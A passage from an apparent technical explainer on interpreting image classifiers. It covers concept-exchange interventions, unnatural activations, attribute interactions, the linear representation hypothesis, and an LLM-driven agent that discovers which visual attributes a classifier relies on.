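The test itself partly creates the link between magnitude and damage, because setting a highly active unit to zero changes it more than zeroing a less active one. Replacing each unit's activation with its average over all images would make the comparison fairer. The study also concerned whole categories, such as "bookcase", rather than attributes such as hair length.

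### Exchanging concepts between images

A researcher can also replace part of an image's features with the corresponding part from another image, instead of deleting it. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, did this with Xception, a convolutional network that detects manipulated videos of faces. They used the method of Doumanoglou and colleagues to learn 16 pairs of directions without labels. Each pair has one direction for reading a concept and one for writing it. They named most of the concepts, such as "fake mouth" and "real nose", by looking at which parts of the face activated them.

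They split the features of each image into a base $X_{bc}$, at which every concept detector is exactly undecided, and a set of coefficients $u$ along the 16 writing directions $S$. The exchange combines the base of a source image $s$ with the coefficients of a target image $t$:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{bc,s} + S^\top u_t$$

The later layers classified the combined features the same way as the target image in 87.34% of cases. In a second test, the team added or removed chosen concepts in images that the detector had misclassified, which corrected the classification of 99.8% of them.

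The exchange supports the claim that the 16 coefficients together carry most of the information that determines the detector's decision. How strongly it does so depends on how often the source and target would have agreed anyway. About 78% of the test images were fake, so if the team drew the pairs at random, the two images would have had the same label in about 66% of pairs. The 87% result would then be a smaller improvement than it would be over a 50% baseline. The exchange also changes all 16 concepts at once, so it can't show that any single concept matters or is correctly named.

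The 99.8% is weaker evidence because the team chose the changes to flip the decision. Many directions would probably flip it if the step were large enough. Steps of the same length in random directions would have been a useful control.

### Activations that no image produces

Changing features directly can give a high score to a concept that is absent from the images, as happened with one of the 16 concepts. Its detector was not active in any training or test image, and the team couldn't name it. Yet moving the features along its direction raised the network's probability for "real" so consistently that the concept scored 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1. The network would respond to this concept if it ever appeared, but that response can't explain the network's decisions on images without the concept.

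Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain why interventions so easily produce unnatural features. Suppose a layer has two features, and the points for real images fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first feature of an image at $(1, 0)$ with the second feature of an image at $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that some of the possible exchanges of this kind must land outside the natural region unless that region is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

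Leaving the region can activate parts of the network that real images never activate. Suppose the next layer contains a unit that computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 1.5)$$

Within the disc, $h_1 + h_2$ is never more than 1.41, so the unit's output is zero for every real image. At $(1, 1)$ its output is 0.5. If the logit depends on this unit, the exchange will change the logit through a mechanism that is inactive on real images. The change might match the researcher's prediction, which would make the wrong explanation look right.

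Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including adding a difference of means to the features, moved features away from their natural distribution. Unnatural features aren't always a problem. If the next step multiplies the features $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding a change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. But a change that doesn't affect the final output may still invalidate a claim about what happens in the layers between, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim.

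Ablation carries the same risk, since a whole group of units may never be zero at once for a real image. Some of the damage in the ablation experiment may therefore have come from giving later layers an input unlike any they received in training. A researcher can check for this by measuring how far the changed features are from those of real images, and comparing that with the distance between the features of two samples of real images.

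Edited images have a related problem, because artefacts too subtle for people to notice can still affect a classifier. But people can look at an edited face and reject it if it seems fake, as the raters of the generated faces did, and they can't do that with a list of 2,048 numbers. A researcher who has an image editor can also use it to check a direction inside the network, by running the original and edited images through the classifier and testing whether the features move along the direction that the intervention used.

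## Missing attributes, interactions and nonlinear dependence

A researcher can fit a linear summary correctly, on a balanced audit set with accurate labels, and still miss how the network decides. This happens when the effect of one attribute depends on another, when a layer doesn't encode an attribute along a single direction, or when the list of attributes leaves out one that affects the decision.

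### Effects that cancel

Suppose a classifier gives a face a score of 2 if the face has either long hair or a beard, but not both, and 0 otherwise. The audit set contains equal numbers of faces with each of the four combinations.

| | No beard | Beard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Long hair | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Long-haired and short-haired faces have the same average score, so the coefficient for long hair is 0. The coefficient for beards is 0 for the same reason. The linear model predicts 1 for every face, and its $R^2$ is 0. Yet changing short hair to long raises the score by 2 if the face has no beard and lowers it by 2 if it has one, so the coefficient of 0 is correct only as an average of the two effects.

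Adding the product of the two attributes to the model solves the problem:

$$z = 2 \times \text{long hair} + 2 \times \text{beard} - 4 \times (\text{long hair} \times \text{beard})$$

This fits every score exactly, so $R^2$ is 1. The coefficient of 2 for long hair is now its effect on faces without a beard. On bearded faces the effect is 2 − 4 = −2. If the researcher codes the attributes as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the same fit has coefficients of 0 for both attributes and −1 for the product. So once a model contains products, the coefficients of the single attributes depend on the coding.

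Partial cancellation is harder to notice. Suppose half of the faces have long hair and 10% have beards, whatever their hair length. The coefficient for long hair is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. This has the wrong sign for every bearded face, even though the summary seems reasonable, with an $R^2$ of 0.64. If 90% of the faces had beards, the coefficient would be −1.6, so two careful audits of the same classifier could report opposite effects.

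*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) demonstrates cancellation in a model fitted to simulated data. The outcome rose by 5 per unit of $x_2$ when another variable was positive and fell by 5 per unit when that variable was negative. The model's average prediction, plotted against $x_2$, was almost flat. Separate lines for each observation showed its prediction rising steeply with $x_2$ in some cases and falling in others. Without interactions, these lines would all have been parallel. In a model of Boston house prices, the average line for the age of the homes was also nearly flat, but predictions tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and fall in districts with smaller ones.

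For an image classifier, the equivalent is to edit the hair length in each face and plot all the changes in logit. In the invented example, half the changes would be 2 and half would be −2. The directional derivatives for individual images can serve the same purpose, except at the last layer, where they are all equal.

### Finding interactions without editing images

A researcher without an image editor can fit the model separately to faces with and without beards, which gives slopes of −2 and 2 in the example. If the researcher doesn't know which attribute to split on, *REPID* (2022) can help choose one by looking for regions of the data in which the individual lines have similar shapes. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out that REPID finds different regions for each variable and can mislead when variables are correlated, and proposes regions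 that reduce the interactions among several variables at once. *GRANITE* (2026) also looks for regions where the variables depend less on one another, which brings different explanation methods closer to agreement. These tools need inputs that they can vary one at a time, so for images a researcher would have to apply them to a flexible model of the labelled attributes, which may not behave like the classifier.

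Residuals, the differences between the actual scores and the linear model's predictions, can also reveal an interaction. In the example they average 0 for both long and short hair, so a plot against hair length alone shows no trend. But when they are averaged for each combination of the two attributes, the result is −1 for faces with both attributes or neither, and 1 for faces with exactly one. With 30 attributes there are 435 pairs to check, and a 5% significance test on each would flag about 22 by chance, so any interaction found this way needs confirming on new images. A common shortcut is to try products only for attributes that already have large coefficients, but this would miss the interaction in the example.

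Whether two attributes interact can also depend on the scale of the output. In their study of gender classifiers on generated faces, Balakrishnan and colleagues caution that their assumption of independent effects "can be a poor one". The gap in error rates between women and men was fairly steady from young adulthood to middle age, but it changed for children, teenagers and older people. They also note that the error rates for combinations of skin colour and hair length don't simply add up. That alone doesn't contradict their logistic regression, which adds effects on the log-odds scale. With no interaction in the log-odds, an attribute that multiplies the odds of an error by 2.25 would raise a 10% error rate to 20% and a 40% error rate to 60%. But if an attribute's effect reverses direction, as in the invented example, a change of scale can't remove the interaction.

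A linear probe can miss an attribute's effect if the effect changes direction over the attribute's range. If a logit is highest for medium-length hair and equally low for very short and very long hair, a straight line fitted to a symmetric range of lengths will have a slope of 0. The problem will appear as a curve in a plot of the residuals against hair length. Adding a squared term, or using separate labels for short, medium and long hair, will usually fix it.

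### Do networks encode attributes as directions?

Linear probes and CAVs also assume that a layer encodes each attribute along a direction in its feature space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent everything they use as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some things that way.

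The best theoretical argument for image classifiers comes from Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They assume that a few underlying factors determine each image, and that these factors form a point $s$ on a sphere. Different points give different images, and the points for category $c$ scatter evenly around a centre $v_c$. If the categories are equally common, the difference between two logits of an ideal classifier must then be

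$$(w_c - w_{c'}) \cdot h = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c'}) \cdot s$$

where $\kappa$ measures how tightly each category clusters. The right-hand side is linear in the factors. With enough well-spread categories, these equations force the features $h$ to be a linear function of $s$ too, so a linear probe can read every factor.

The proof requires training to reach the lowest possible loss, and real photographs need not follow the assumed pattern. In simulations that did follow it, linear maps recovered the factors with an $R^2$ of 99.8% when there were five, but only 82.1% when there were 20 and 65.5% when the categories were tightly clustered. Reizinger and colleagues also fitted linear probes to a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The probes predicted most of the human-labelled factors, such as pose and texture, significantly better than chance. Beating chance is a much weaker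 result than the theorem's perfect recovery, and some factors, such as brightness, could be read from the raw pixels.

The blog post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* offers more circumstantial evidence. It lists many linear methods that work surprisingly well, including directions for long hair and sunglasses in networks that generate faces. It also raises the main objection to such lists, that people who search with linear tools may find only what is linear.

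The strong version of the hypothesis has clear counterexamples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. Lee and colleagues describe language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A probe for the number of the day would do badly on this circle, because Sunday is next to Monday, but two probes for the sine and cosine of the angle would work. An object's orientation raises the same difficulty, and Reizinger and colleagues excluded such factors from one of their tests. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports another arrangement, in which a language model tracks the number of characters in a line with a family of features, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55. The paper compares these features to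 the curve detectors in vision networks.

An encoding can also look nonlinear because the researcher has chosen the wrong label. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but they could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A piece is black if it belongs to the current player and that player is black, or if neither is true. Colour therefore combines two simpler attributes, just as the invented score combined hair and beards. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear encoding means little unless it specifies the network, layer, attribute and dataset.

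### One direction, two features

In a small text classifier published as a puzzle and solved in 2026, a linear probe failed to detect a property that the network labels accurately. The network labels short texts for eight properties, such as whether they mention food or a country, with more than 95% accuracy on each. For seven properties, a linear probe on a hidden layer of 64 features ranked a text with the property above one without it at least 99.5% of the time. For "country", it did so 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing, while a small neural network used as a probe did so 98.7% of the time.

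The same direction encoded both food and country. If $t$ is a text's position along that direction, the sign of $t$ indicates whether the text mentions food, and a value of $t$ close to zero indicates that it mentions a country. The value of $t^2$ alone was enough to rank texts for "country" correctly 97.6% of the time. The two properties were almost perfectly balanced in the texts, so a correlation between them can't explain the result.

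The average of $t$ is about the same for texts with and without a country. The difference of means therefore has almost no component along this direction, and a least-squares probe gives it almost no weight. Later layers can still use the information, because

$$|t| = \max(0, t) + \max(0, -t)$$

and each term on the right is something an ordinary unit can compute. The final weighted sum has no such step. An attribute that the last layer encoded only in this way could change how widely the logits spread, but not their average.

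This network shows that such an encoding is possible, not that it is common. A second network, trained to hide "country" from a linear probe, produced a similar gap (51.9% against 97.4%).

The obvious remedy is to compare linear and nonlinear probes, but a flexible probe may itself compute the attribute. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that flexible nonlinear maps gave near-perfect results throughout a network's training, while the results of linear maps followed the network's own performance more closely. The paper leans towards a linear encoding in that case but acknowledges that it has no formal justification for the inference. The evidence from the text classifier is more convincing because a probe that only squares one number can learn almost nothing itself.

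If an attribute has a large coefficient in an attribute-to-output model but a linear probe can't decode it from a given layer, one likely explanation is that the layer encodes the attribute nonlinearly.

### Directions that hold for only some images

A direction in a vision network may be valid for one kind of picture and useless for another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this on 46 convolutional and transformer networks in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, raised fingers or rendered spheres, they paired each picture of two things with a similar picture of three. They then subtracted the features within each pair and checked whether the differences pointed the same way.

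Within one kind of image, the differences agreed more than chance would predict in 99.1% of tests, but a direction from one kind of image fitted another kind better than chance in only 52.2%. The direction for two-to-three failed to transfer in 8 of 12 cases for a vision transformer trained on labelled categories, but transferred in all 12 for CLIP, which learned from captioned images. A direction can beat chance and still match only weakly, as CLIP's average cosine similarities across kinds of image were only 0.08 to 0.29.

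Transfer depended on whether the attribute looked the same in each setting. Dog-to-horse transferred in 99.3% of tests and young-to-old in 94.6%, but dry-to-wet in only 18.3%. Hair colour looks similar in most photographs, so its direction may transfer fairly well. For an attribute such as "dirty", an audit set that mixes kitchens and carpets may produce a compromise direction that describes neither. Fitting a probe to each kind of image and testing it on the others would show whether this happens.

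### Attributes that nobody listed

Sometimes the summary fails because the attribute list lacks an attribute the classifier depends on. ELUDE's low-rank remainder and ICON's unexplained share measure how much the list leaves out, but they don't identify what is missing.

Before looking for new attributes, a researcher can check whether the existing ones would suffice in a more flexible model. Identical labels limit $R^2$ for logits, just as they limit fidelity. The highest possible $R^2$ is the variance of the average logits for each combination of labels, divided by the total variance. In the example with beards, this limit is 1 but the linear model's $R^2$ is 0, so the problem is an interaction. In the earlier set of 1,000 faces, whose logit depended on hair length and noise, the limit and the linear model's $R^2$ are both 0.69. Adding products of hair length and colour could not help,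 and the remaining variance must come from something unlabelled. The check needs several images for each combination, so it suits short lists of attributes.

An AI agent can help to find the missing names. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, most of them at MIT, built one called SAIA around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It receives a classifier and a category, such as "teddy bear", and works in a loop:

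1. It retrieves the real images with the highest scores and proposes attributes that might explain them.
2. It writes code to generate new images or edit existing ones, runs the classifier on them and revises its hypotheses until it settles on one.
3. A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of images that should score high if the hypothesis is right, and ten that should score low. All of them contain the object, but only the first ten have the proposed attribute. An image generator produces the pictures.
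4. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent uses the results to start another round.

In one run, the agent first proposed that a teddy-bear classifier favoured educational settings. The highest-scoring test images showed a child playing with the bear, so the agent tested that idea in the next round. The team capped the loop at ten rounds, but most runs stopped after two to four.

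### Planted dependences

To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers whose dependence on particular attributes was known, covering 18 kinds of dependence. They did this by combining two existing networks. An object detector scores the image for an object, such as a bird. A second network checks for the planted attribute, such as a beach, and the combined system reduces the score if the attribute is missing. Other planted attributes included colours, materials and the sex or age of a person with the object. Some classifiers reversed familiar associations, including a tie detector that responded more to ties on women.

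The main measure was how often a description correctly predicted whether a generated image would score high or low. SAIA's results improved over the rounds and approached those of the true description. They beat a method that only summarises the top-scoring images, an earlier agent called MAIA that doesn't check its conclusions, and the best of ten MAIA-style runs. However, this measure favours SAIA because it closely resembles the test SAIA uses to decide whether to continue. When GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the truth, it preferred SAIA's in 59% to 62% of comparisons for strong dependences, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

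Li and colleagues also built ten classifiers that depended on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five that required both, and MAIA found both in none. Of the five that required either one, SAIA found both attributes in only one, probably because it tended to stop after finding the first. A linear summary would do well on these either-one classifiers if both attributes were on its list. For a rule that adds 1 when at least one of two uncorrelated attributes is present, with each present in half the images, each attribute gets a coefficient of 0.5 and the $R^2$ is 0.67.

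### What the agent found, and what it costs

On real networks, the agent reported that CLIP matched pictures to "teacher" more strongly when they showed a classroom, and to "scientist" when they showed a traditional laboratory. It found that YOLOv8, an object detector tested for driving scenes, responded more to pedestrians near crosswalks and to cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees. The team then compared real photographs with and without the reported attributes.

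| Average score with / without the attribute | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences have the expected sign, but their sizes change on real photographs. The CLIP effects shrink, and the one for wine glasses almost disappears, while the YOLOv8 effects grow. The real photographs also differ in other ways. For instance, pedestrians on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera, which would make them easier to detect. Adding a crosswalk to the same street scene would be a better test.

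A run of ten rounds costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. This is practical for a few categories, but running two to four rounds for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories would take one card two to eight weeks. A linear summary needs labels for the audit set only once and can then cover every category in minutes.

Unlike the linear model, the agent can suggest attributes that nobody thought to label. But it doesn't estimate aggregate dependence, because its test images come from prompts rather than a stated population. A researcher can combine the two methods by labelling the audit set for "crosswalk", refitting the linear model and checking whether $R^2$ rises on held-out images.

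Every classifier in the benchmark has a planted dependence, and the agent is instructed to find one, so the scores don't measure how often it would report a dependence that isn't there. The instructions also give preferences for white dogs and for surfboards on beaches as examples, and some of the benchmark's classifiers have similar preferences, for white objects and beach settings. These classifiers have one or two strong dependences, whereas a trained network may have dozens of weak, overlapping ones. Because the team specified nearly all the attributes in words, the benchmark can't test whether the agent would detect a visual property that people have no name for.
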